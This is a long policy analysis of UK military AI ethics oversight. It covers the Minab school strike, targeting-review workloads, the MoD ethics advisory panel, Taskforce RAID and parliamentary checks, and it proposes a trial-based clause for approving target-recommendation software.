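American officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common kind of human error in war. The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive had also pointed to a human decision-maker, but admitted he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets. Amnesty International USA criticised him for shifting the blame and called for the investigation to cover the use of AI.

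The officials' view has considerable merit. Militaries bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. If somebody failed to update a database after a school opened beside a base, a paper target list would have contained the same mistake.

But a human error does not rule out a failure of human control. A person may have entered the old data, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and another person may have approved it without seeing its age. Both people would have made a mistake, but the software would have helped make the old data look current to the second. Knowing that a human made the final decision does not help much either, because the officer in front of the approve button can make that decision without having control.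 To show whether anyone controlled the Minab strike, investigators would have to publish what the reviewers saw, whether it included the date of the evidence, how long they had, and what happened to the warnings.

Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake", arguing that American forces clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. On that view, whether the bad information came from a person or from software makes little legal difference, because people have a duty to check it either way.

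Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated search for schools near a target could well have caught this error, but it would be much less useful if it relied on the same outdated database as the software that proposed the target.

### A thousand targets in a day

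The number of people who reviewed the first day's targets is not public. If, for illustration, 20 review teams had each worked the full 24 hours without a break, they would have had 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total. With one team per target, that is 28.8 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets.

The time available for each target depends on the assumed number of teams. Five teams would have had 7.2 minutes, and 100 teams would have had 2 hours and 24 minutes. O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets had been struck by the one-month mark. Over 30 days, the same 20 teams would have had about 66 minutes for each target, still working without a break.

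The calculation may also be misleading, because planners probably reviewed many fixed targets, such as bases, long before the war and could have spent days on each one. But a target reviewed that early may have changed by the time of the attack. Commanders who want checks that are both careful and current need more reviewers or fewer targets.

In twenty-eight minutes, somebody who thinks to look can discover that a building has a website with photographs of schoolchildren, but that is much too little time to study recent imagery, estimate civilian casualties, take legal advice and question the original intelligence. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes will follow.

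When reviewers have more targets to check each day, more errors get through even if the reviewers are just as accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of recommended targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those. At 100 targets a day, one wrong target gets through every five days. At 1,000 a day, two get through every day. If the faster pace causes reviewers to catch only three in ten, 14 get through every day. A commander who increases the number of strikes tenfold therefore needs much better checking to keep the number of mistakes the same.

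Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides, which he doesn't think is the source of the biggest risk. He reasoned that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody has challenged, and that AI that copies existing practice can make those errors faster. He also said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

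Checking a strike afterwards would help protect people from later strikes, though not those in the first building. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school in Minab had been struck. More than 120 days later there was still no final public account, so other forces that use similar software have had little official evidence to learn from.

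### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

Britain is also trying to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The British Army's ASGARD programme is linking sensors, software and weapons so that units can strike faster and from further away. Soldiers tried the system out in Estonia in May 2025, during a large military exercise.

The Digital Targeting Web applies the same idea across all the armed forces. Ministers announced it around the time of the Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, with more than £1 billion of funding and a target date of 2027. In the ministry's example, a sensor on a ship or in space might identify a threat for an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation to disable. The web should let a commander choose from many more weapons than one unit has. However, the person who approves an attack may know less about where the information came from, since the sensor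 may belong to a different service hundreds of kilometres away.

The ministry's general rule on human decisions, set in 2022, is that human involvement must be appropriate to the context. This places only limited constraints on a network in which software proposes a target and an officer approves it, because the approval is already a form of involvement.

JSP 936 is more useful here because it covers decision-support tools and requires meaningful human control in every mode. For either programme, that should mean examining the whole chain from sensor to weapon. If one team assesses the sensor software, another the ranking and a third the choice of weapon, each may reasonably assume that another team is checking whether the target is real.

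The approval step could also become easier to remove. Once a network can find a target, rank it and match it to a weapon, an officer's click may be the only thing that separates it from an autonomous weapon system. Ministers might then want to take the human out of the loop, an option Al Carns had asked for. If officers had already been approving almost every recommendation, advocates of removing the click could cite that record as evidence that it was an unnecessary delay. The same record might equally show that officers had never had time to disagree.

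The ministry could find out which by planting false targets during an exercise, where approving one does no harm. It could repeat the test with older pictures, a faster stream of recommendations or no access to the original video, to see which change makes officers miss the most false targets. The same kind of test would suit the redeployment tool.

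## Who can check the ministry

JSP 936 leaves the Ministry of Defence to judge whether its own projects follow the five principles. The ministry set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to challenge its thinking, but the panel could object to a policy without being able to block it. Courts and safety regulators can block some things, but they don't enforce the principles.

### How the panel worked

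Under the Ministry of Defence's terms of reference, the ministry's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, was to chair the panel. Membership was by invitation only, and the permanent secretary decided whether a conflict of interest ruled anyone out. Four senior officials and officers represented defence. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which drafted the principles, also wrote the panel's briefings and took its minutes.

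The panel's job was to advise on "principles, policies and frameworks", so nobody had to show it a particular weapon or operation. It could not make decisions, and the ministry said in 2022 that the panel had taken no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Its advice also had no separate route to ministers, because the permanent secretary was responsible for advising them on AI ethics.

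Officials first showed the panel drafts of the principles, then from October 2021 mostly brought plans for putting them into practice. That month members also considered whether an independent board should check the ministry's AI, according to Drone Wars UK. The ministry later left these checks to each defence organisation, under its own Responsible AI Senior Officer. In December 2025 the head of the AI and autonomy unit asked the panel how to update the 2022 policy. The Ministry of Defence's minutes describe the update as "emerging thinking", so members could still influence it.

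Under JSP 936, the second permanent secretary approves the projects with the most serious ethical risks. The Ministry of Defence's minutes show that Paul Lincoln, who held that post, chaired the panel in January 2024, and *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) shows that he chaired it again a year later. Members were therefore advising someone who could refuse a project but who was also one of the people they were supposed to challenge.

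Drone Wars UK complained in 2023 that top officials were losing interest. The permanent secretary, Stephen Lovegrove, had chaired the first meeting, his deputy the third, and a director general, one rank lower, the fifth. Lincoln's arrival partly reversed this. But in December 2025 the chief scientific adviser, Tim Dafforn, stood in for another director general, and the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

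### Eleven meetings in almost five years

According to Drone Wars UK, the plan in March 2021 was for the panel to meet every quarter. But under its terms of reference, the panel is expected to meet "not more than once a quarter". The December 2025 meeting was its eleventh, whereas quarterly meetings would have totalled 19 or 20 by then.

The panel met three times in 2021, once in 2022, twice in 2023, three times in 2024 and twice in 2025. Three of the gaps between meetings lasted about nine months. The ministry published the principles during the first of these three gaps, and ministers announced the Digital Targeting Web during the third.

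The terms of reference asked members to set aside about two hours a quarter for meetings, or roughly 40 hours over this period. The February 2025 meeting lasted two hours and the December one an hour and a half. If the others fell within that range, the panel spent between 16.5 and 22 hours in meetings. Members could also comment on drafts between meetings. In December they asked to meet more often, and the ministry agreed to draw up a schedule.

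### From confidential to published minutes

The ministry originally planned not to publish the panel's minutes, though people could request them under freedom of information law. Outside members could talk about military AI in general but not disclose details of the panel's discussions.

In 2023 Mariarosaria Taddeo, a member of the panel, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained to her that he had no idea how often the panel had met, and asked whether the ministry had funded any of its academics. Taddeo told him that these were "very good questions" and that the need for more transparency came up at every meeting. According to Drone Wars UK, she received research funding from the ministry's laboratory, Dstl.

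The papers that Drone Wars UK obtained later that year covered the terms of reference and the first five meetings. The Ministry of Defence now publishes the panel's minutes on its website. Members had wanted this for some time, but the campaigners' release seems to have helped, given the timing.

### Advice or a veto

Taddeo supported the panel but hoped nobody would think it enough. She compared the five principles to those in a constitution, because they are very general and written in plain language. She warned that practitioners applying the principles on their own might reduce them to simple operational measures and overlook cases where two principles conflict. She proposed a second board to oversee this work, "a panel with a stick" that could "veto or review operations". The board would also have to meet high standards of transparency and accountability.

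The panel discussed its future in July 2022 and favoured staying advisory, to protect its independence and keep discussion open. These aims are reasonable, because someone who has approved a weapon shares responsibility for it and may find it harder to criticise later. Officials are also more likely to bring unfinished plans, like the policy update in December 2025, to people who cannot block them.

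But the panel was not very independent to begin with, since the ministry chaired it, chose its members and wrote its briefings. Frank discussion also doesn't seem to require that the panel have no power or that its minutes stay secret. In July 2022, when the minutes were still confidential, one member called the UK's position cautious rather than world-leading. The published minutes from December 2025 are about as blunt, recording members' view that the government's 2025 defence review had missed an opportunity by not sufficiently recognising the ministry's responsibility for shaping the law and norms on military AI.

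The two positions are also compatible. Taddeo wanted a board with a different remit, so the panel could have stayed as it was. The new board's veto would be more practical if it applied before a system enters service rather than to individual strikes. A veto over strikes would often be too slow, and it would make it unclear whether the commander or the board was responsible.

For the radar-hunting munition, the board could approve use over open desert and refuse use over towns, instead of leaving that decision to the duty holder. It could later check launch records to see whether units had kept to its limits. The board would need security clearance, its own staff and far more than two hours a quarter, which seems reasonable for the few weapons that choose their own targets.

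An easier reform would be to appoint a chair from outside the ministry. The Government Digital Service's advisory panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 14 external members. It is also only advisory, but its chair is independent of the officials it advises.

### The planned AI Expert Advisory Group

In June 2026 the government launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) to get AI tools to the armed forces faster. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reported later that year that the ministry had also replaced the ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The article criticised the change, saying experts were "apparently being preferred to ethics".

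Official sources do not confirm this. The ministry promised in the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* that it "will establish" the group, "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. It did not announce that the panel would close, and in August its web page still described the panel in the present tense. The group may well be meant as a successor, since the panel had no confirmed chair six months earlier, but that is a guess.

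The group is to include "technical, frontier, ethical and operational delivery experts", so the claim that experts are replacing ethics is also too strong. But ethics is only one of the four kinds of expertise listed, and it no longer appears in the body's name. The group's stated purpose is to keep embedding "this approach", presumably the responsible approach that the panel had advised on, as the ministry expands its use of AI. The ministry does not appear to have published the group's members or terms of reference by early December, so it isn't clear whether an ethicist in the group could ask to see a project's risk assessment.

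Keir Starmer and John Healey launched the taskforce shortly before they left office, so it is now up to their successors to set up the group.

### Taskforce RAID's exemptions

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, the taskforce has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. It will first work on processing intelligence, understanding radio signals and other battlefield information, automating military planning, and autonomous systems. The ministry will measure the taskforce's success by the "operational advantage" it delivers.

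The taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". In the same announcement, the government promised that the taskforce would work within "strict policies and assurance processes", like all defence AI activity, but did not specify whether it must follow JSP 936 or is exempt from it.

The directive probably still applies in full. In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard cited JSP 936 when asked about ethical frameworks, and said that all AI in defence "must be legal and responsible" (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)). He said this before the taskforce existed, but the government has not announced an exception since. The exemptions most likely cover spending approvals and purchasing rules.

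Even so, the taskforce's exemption from a financial control could weaken ethical oversight. Under JSP 936, the investment committee may also be the body that approves projects with a "major" ethical risk. If the exemption let the taskforce buy software that ranks possible targets without going to that committee, somebody else would have to approve the ethical risk, and the public documents do not name anyone. The ministry could settle this by stating that every RAID project still needs its normal ethical approval, even if it is exempt from financial approval.

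In their June letter to all staff, the UK Ministry of Defence's leaders also promised to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. This could help a taskforce that needs to work quickly, but evaluating a model will not show whether the officer using it has time to disagree with it.

### What other bodies can stop

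The other main checks come from lawyers and regulators inside the ministry, and from Parliament and the courts outside it.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Government lawyers | A new weapon that international law would prohibit |
| Defence Safety Authority | A regulator within the ministry | An unsafe activity |
| Parliamentary committees | MPs and peers | Nothing directly; they question witnesses and publish findings |
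| Courts | Judges | An unlawful decision, if somebody brings a case |

An Article 36 review comes early enough to prevent harm, but it covers only whether a weapon is legal. The radar-hunting munition could pass because it has lawful uses, even if a unit later launched it over a town. Networks are even harder to review. POST describes the Digital Targeting Web as a series of interconnected systems, and lawyers could find each missile and drone in it lawful without anyone examining how quickly the whole network presents targets to an officer.

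The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety across the armed forces and investigates accidents. If a frigate's automatic interceptors fired at a friendly helicopter during an exercise, the Authority could order the navy to stop using the automatic mode. It does much less to protect people near a target, because harm from a weapon that works as intended is more a matter for the law of war than for a safety regulator.

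Parliament can make the ministry explain itself in public. In March 2024 the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee took evidence for *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024) from the procurement minister, Lincoln and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, who appears in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024). MPs could therefore question the panel's chair and one of its military members. But the contents page of the Defence Committee's report, on UK Parliament's website, lists chapters on the AI industry, procurement, data, skills and allies, and none on ethics or human control, which suggests that the committee's main concern was how to get more AI into defence.

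Written questions are a weaker tool, because ministers can answer them in very general terms. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AI companies under contract to the armed forces could be legally required to run fully autonomous lethal operations. Pollard replied six weeks later, citing "rigorous" procurement and assurance, the ministry's legal obligations and its published ethical principles (Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026)). Parliamentarians can use the principles as a standard for holding the ministry to account, although ministers can also quote them as reassurance.

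Parliament has more control over money. According to the Ministry of Defence's statement of its financial accountability, the permanent secretary is the ministry's accounting officer and must report to Parliament on how the ministry has used public funds. If a minister insists on spending that does not meet the Treasury's standards, the accounting officer must ask for a written order, which the government normally publishes. The principles include no similar procedure for a duty holder who refuses to accept a weapon. A rule that only a minister could overrule the refusal, and only in writing, would be easier to introduce than Taddeo's board and would make it harder for a superior to quietly find someone else to accept the weapon.

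Courts have the strongest powers, since they can overturn a decision, award damages and punish soldiers for crimes. But somebody has to bring a case, and a family abroad may never learn that software helped to choose the target. British judges are also reluctant to second-guess military operations. An aircraft technician whom the redeployment tool had marked down for taking parental leave would find it much easier to bring a case, because the technician knows about the posting and who the employer is, and can use ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

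These outside checks all depend on someone knowing that a system exists. Drone Wars UK compiled a list of 26 British military AI programmes in 2026, and the ministry refused to give details of three, the air force's Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Secrecy has also limited what outsiders know about the American strike on the school in Minab, although Bloomberg published a detailed account with anonymous comments from officials involved in the inquiry. According to Drone Wars UK, these officials said some staff had relied too much on the Maven targeting software, and some had expected it to flag out-of-date information.

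## Are the principles too vague to constrain practice?

A principle constrains practice if it sometimes makes people refuse or change a system they would otherwise have used. There is little published evidence that the five principles have done this. One supplier says its workshops influenced the point at which a person became involved, but nobody has named a system that the ministry rejected because of a principle. Critics often blame vague wording, but they use that phrase for four separate complaints, and better wording would not answer all of them.

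### Four complaints

Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained to the Lords in April 2024 that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left even "goals" and "parameters" undefined (Hansard, 2024). "Appropriate" and "meaningful" have the same problem. A month earlier, the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee had asked the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, to define meaningful human control. He answered with another phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", then gave an example: people decide what the Phalanx naval gun may shoot down and when to switch it on. The example is clearer than either phrase, but a team building a different kind of system still has to guess how much human control would be enough.

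Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford philosopher on the ethics panel, was concerned that the principles, which the ministry does not rank, could conflict. For example, an analyst would understand a target recommendation better after seeing the intercepted radio message it was based on. But showing the message to more people puts a secret source at risk, and the reliability principle requires systems to be secure. A team could therefore cite a principle to support either choice.

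Lord Clement-Jones, who had proposed the Lords inquiry into AI weapons, objected that the policy did not clearly rule anything out. He said in the same debate that the 2022 statement acknowledged a line machines should not cross but lacked detail on where it was. At the ethics panel's July 2022 meeting, a member argued that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that ethical principles are pointless if they do not get in the way of unethical conduct.

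They also objected that decisions on ethics would rest with "the same people who are responsible for winning battles". Better drafting could define terms, rank the principles and set limits, but the ministry would still judge its own compliance unless an outside body had a veto.

### What the Lords committee asked for

The most thorough official criticism came from the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, which published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Drone Wars UK also noted that the committee's members all came from the political and military establishment, which, if true, made it hard for the government to dismiss the findings as hostile.

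The committee supported the aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible", but concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). It was surprised that the UK had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon, and thought this made it harder to write meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. It proposed two definitions:

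- A fully autonomous weapon system can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.
- A partially autonomous weapon system has some degree of decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging a target.

The second definition is very broad, since a missile that only classifies what it sees might qualify. The first could have caused the government more trouble because it depends on what a weapon can do. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode might count, at least if it could kill the crew of an aircraft, and ministers would then have found it hard to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

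The committee accepted that "context-appropriate" human control was hard to define. The minimum level of involvement would depend on how complex and transparent the system was, how well its operators were trained, and where, when and for how long they used it. The committee did not propose a minimum itself, but it wanted the ministry to work this out, from design to deployment, and to take particular care over selecting and attacking targets. It called for meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon, so that it would be clear who was accountable. It also wanted operators to have the knowledge and confidence to override the machine. Finally, it asked for proof that reviews of new weapons could handle weapons that keep learning, including thresholds for when a changed weapon needs a new review.

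The government accepted most of this in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, published in February 2024. It defined human involvement as the points in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit the system's behaviour. It said that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". This ranking is useful, but the government did not say how much more control a city requires. It also said that a new review of weapons that learn "would be appropriate" after material changes, but did not define "material".

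### Why the government refused a definition

The ministry had told the inquiry that terms such as "autonomous weapon" had taken on a meaning beyond their literal one, and that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks. In its formal reply, the government gave three further reasons for refusing to adopt a definition.

It argued that the law of armed conflict already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee, so a definition would add no protection. It also feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. With Russia at war in Ukraine, it called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time". It also objected that the committee's definitions were based on what a weapon could do at one stage of its life and left out the controls on it at other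 stages. A ban based on them might cover a weapon that had the potential for autonomy even if its users had disabled that function.

The last objection is the strongest, because a frigate's interceptors are much less worrying if the navy has locked them in manual mode. But it is a reason against banning everything that meets the definition, which the committee had not proposed. The committee wanted an international agreement prohibiting systems that could not comply with the law, and left open whether the agreement should be binding. A ministry can define a category to decide which weapons need a closer look. The United States has done this since 2012, with a definition much like the committee's, and still opposes a binding treaty, so a definition evidently does not commit a government to a ban.

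In the April debate, the defence minister, Lord Minto, said that states acting in bad faith could use a definition to constrain the legitimate research of responsible ones. Browne had just reminded him of Taddeo's opposite concern, that loose terms let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without calling them that. Both could happen, but Minto's concern applies to a definition in a treaty, which would bind Britain and might not restrain Russia. It does not explain why British officials should lack a working definition for their own decisions, since the ministry could change that definition whenever it liked. Browne had pointed out that even a provisional definition would show what the government currently thought.

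### What has happened since

The government kept some of its promises. By the time of the debate, it had published the minutes of the ethics panel's first six meetings. JSP 936 followed in November 2024, though the government had promised it to the committee for "early 2024". The committee had also asked for the panel's remit to cover the use of AI in autonomous weapons and in armed conflict, and the Ministry of Defence replied that both were already in scope.

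Three months before Labour took office in July 2024, its defence spokesperson in the Lords, Baroness Anderson, said in the debate that defence was "rarely an ideal area for ambiguity" and suggested an agreed framework if ministers found a definition unhelpful. As far as public documents show, Labour has not adopted the committee's definitions in government. But in September 2026 the UK joined the consensus at the UN on a working definition based on what a weapon can do, an approach the previous government had objected to. By then ministers had also begun to reconsider the rule on human involvement.

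In a written answer of October 2026, published by UK Parliament, the Foreign Office referred to "practical risk-reduction measures" for military AI but did not name any.

Recent critics worry less about definitions than about the pace of adoption. In *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* (June 2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz contrasted the 2022 statement, which emphasised ethics, with the 2025 defence review, which noted that Britain's competitors were unlikely to share its standards. She also cited an American estimate that the Maven targeting system could let a small army team make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 36 seconds per decision. The principle of understanding does not help anyone decide whether that is enough.

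*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026), by three researchers at the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends changing how commanders delegate authority to allow fast targeting while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. Delegation could weaken one British safeguard if it moves decisions away from the senior people who accepted the risk.

In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson warned that rapid investment in military AI without safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They added that Britain will continue to rely on American technology. This reliance makes vague principles harder to apply, because a British official may have to judge whether people understand a system well enough when its designers work for a foreign company. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) also lists concerns about reliance on private contractors, secrecy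 and weak safeguards.

### The scholarly case

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI principles have a more basic problem than their wording, because AI development lacks the conditions that make principles work in medicine. Many sets of AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which are also short and general. But doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient a duty of care. They also have professional norms settled over a long history and tested methods for turning principles into practice, and regulators and courts can punish them. Without these conditions, agreement on a word such as "fairness" may only hide disagreement about what to do.

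Defence is a mixed case. Officers belong to an old profession with its own norms, and military courts can punish them. In these respects they are closer to doctors than to software engineers. But an officer's first loyalty is not to the people a weapon may harm. The engineers who supply the software are usually unlicensed, and the ministry's methods for applying the principles are only a few years old. In its reply to the Lords, the ministry said it was exploring a licence for military operators of AI, with regular re-certification. This would supply some of what Mittelstadt found missing, but only for the operators.

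Taddeo worked on the missing method for interpreting the principles. In April 2023 she presented an approach to the ethics panel, based on research the ministry's own laboratory had commissioned, and officials blacked out the details before releasing the minutes. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024), which she wrote with Alexander Blanchard and Christopher Thomas, sets out a method using the ministry's principles as its example. An independent board with members from several fields first chooses a suitably detailed model of the system's life cycle, then works out what each principle requires at each stage, and finally sets criteria for balancing the principles in that use.

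For the targeting software with the intercepted message, a board might decide at the design stage that the screen must show the age of each piece of evidence. During use, it might require that the analyst can ask a cleared colleague to check the message. Its balancing criterion could be that secrecy may hide the source of the evidence but never its age. This would protect the source while still giving the analyst the most important warning, that the evidence may be out of date.

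This method answers the complaint about conflicts between principles well, because somebody settles them before an officer has to act. It also avoids imposing a single, crude ranking of the principles on every use. But it depends on an independent board to interpret the principles, and the ministry doesn't have one. If the project team interpreted them instead, it could choose whatever requirements its system already met.

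### The case for loose wording

There are good reasons to keep the principles general. In 2024 Minto told the Lords that the ministry had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start. Staff must apply the same five principles to payroll software and to missiles, and no single numerical limit could suit both. A rule that a person must have ten minutes to check each output would be too lax for a decision to dismiss someone and fatal for a ship under attack. Palantir, which makes targeting software and has an interest in avoiding limits on its products, correctly told the Lords committee that nobody can judge a threshold by looking at only one piece of technology, because one automated step may feed into a later human decision.

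Numerical targets can also go out of date. An accuracy target set for 2022 software would probably be much too easy today, and a team that met it might stop trying to improve.

The law of armed conflict, which already applies, relies on open-ended words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and few people think this makes it worthless. Armed forces give these words practical meaning through training, legal advice and rules of engagement. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who advises several defence technology companies, said in the debate that the committee had come to see how well regulated lethal force already was.

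Precise rules can also discourage people from thinking. Enemark points out that following a rule is not always good conduct. Soldiers have sometimes acted well by disobeying an order, or by sparing an enemy they were allowed to kill. An officer with a checklist may complete every item and still miss an ambulance because the list doesn't mention ambulances.

These arguments are stronger against a single fixed number for every use than against having any numbers. The thresholds that Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems requested in 2021 would have varied between uses because, according to the Ministry of Defence, he wanted each weighed against the need for "that use case". His company would have had to meet the thresholds, so he presumably did not think them impossible.

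A threshold also goes out of date more slowly if it describes people or effects instead of technology. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness agreed with the government that definitions tied to technology would soon become redundant, and proposed one based on how a weapon applies force. Limits could similarly be based on, for example, the time a person needs to examine a photograph, which changes very little even though software may improve every month.

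The law does not already settle how much control is enough, or the ministry would not have needed a responsibility principle. The law's open-ended words become clearer as courts and military lawyers apply them to cases, but the ministry does not publish its decisions on AI projects, so outsiders cannot see whether "appropriate" is becoming clearer.

### Two honest officials

One test of how much a principle constrains practice is whether two honest officials with the same facts about a system could make opposite decisions and both comply with it.

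Suppose the system is software that recommends targets to an artillery headquarters, as in the earlier example. It gives one officer 40 recommendations an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. In trials, 3% of the recommendations were wrong, and officers rejected only half of the wrong ones. At those rates, the headquarters would approve 0.6 wrong targets an hour, or about one every 100 minutes. One official accepts the system and the other refuses it.

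| Principle | Why one official accepts | Why the other refuses | Can both comply? | What neither could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | The assessment shows that faster fire will save British soldiers | The same assessment shows too much danger to civilians | Yes | No assessment of the effects on people |
| Responsibility | The officer can reject any target, which seems enough control for the risk | Ninety seconds seems too little | Yes | No named person responsible |
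| Understanding | Officers know how often the software is wrong | Officers cannot tell why it chose a particular target | Yes | Officers with no training in its limits |
| Bias and harm mitigation | The team has already halved the error rate | The remaining errors are still too dangerous | Yes | No attempt to reduce the risk |
| Reliability | The team set a threshold of 95% accuracy, and the software reached 97% | The threshold should have been 99% | Yes | No testing, or a failure to meet the team's own threshold |

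Every principle fails the test, but the last column shows that the principles can still stop a project whose team skipped the work, though not one whose team did the work, found an alarming result and decided to accept it. JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring evidence and sending serious risks to more senior people, but without a fixed limit those people would still have to decide whether to accept the risks.

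The test is demanding. Two honest judges can also disagree about whether a strike would cause excessive harm, and nobody would abolish the rule against such strikes for that reason. Some disagreement is unavoidable when people use judgement. But judges normally publish their reasons, and a higher court can resolve their differences. In the ministry, whether a unit gets the artillery software could depend on who its duty holder is, and nobody outside the ministry would know that another duty holder had refused it.

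### A clause that could fail a system

The clause on duty holders is the best one to rewrite, because it already covers the case of somebody refusing a system. At present, duty holders judge for themselves whether their control is "commensurate with the various risks". A stricter version needs a narrow scope, and Enemark's evidence to the Lords offers a way to set it.

He distinguishes two ways for a person to supervise a weapon. With a "green light", it does not attack unless a person approves. With a "red light", it attacks after a set time unless a person stops it. The stricter arrangement suits cases where over-trusting the machine is more dangerous, and the choice should depend partly on whether the targets are people or objects and on how "cluttered" the area is with civilians or friendly forces. A rule for people and towns can therefore be strict without endangering a ship at sea.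 For software that recommends targets, the clause might read:

> A duty holder must refuse software that recommends targets for attacks on people or in built-up areas unless the officers who will approve the targets have passed a trial. To pass, the officers must reject at least 90 of 100 false targets, mixed with real ones, at the fastest pace planned for operations. Only the defence secretary may overrule a refusal, and must do so in writing. The duty holder must sign a record of the trial's date, pace and results, including how many real targets the officers rejected. The unit must repeat the trial whenever the software or the planned pace changes.

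The artillery software would fail, because its officers would catch only about 50 of the 100 false targets. Both officials would have to refuse it, whatever they thought of the risk. The team could then slow the recommendations, show the officers better evidence or add a second reviewer, and try again. The record includes real targets that officers rejected, because officers could otherwise pass by rejecting every target.

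The number of false targets also matters. Officers who catch only 80% of them on average would still have about a one in five chance of passing a trial with 20 false targets and a pass mark of 18. With 100 false targets and a pass mark of 90, their chance would be less than one in a hundred.

One drawback of the rewrite is the time it would take. If one target in ten were false, officers would have to review 1,000 targets to see 100 false ones. At 40 an hour, that takes 25 hours, so a supplier that updated its software every month would create 300 hours of trials a year for each headquarters. Units might put off useful updates to avoid the trials.

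The clause could also make some attacks less safe. If officers catch 70% of false targets with paper maps and 85% with the software, refusing the software puts civilians at greater risk. The ministry could allow any system that performs better than the existing one, but somebody would have to judge whether the comparison was fair, and two honest officials could again disagree.

Officers who know they are in a trial will probably check targets more carefully than they would at four in the morning in a war, and a team under pressure could plant false targets that are easy to spot. The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. At 90%, the artillery headquarters would still approve a wrong target about every eight hours. Some commanders might also treat a pass as proof that each strike was properly checked. In an emergency, the defence secretary might overrule refusals so often that the written order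 became a formality, although each order would still have a minister's name on it.
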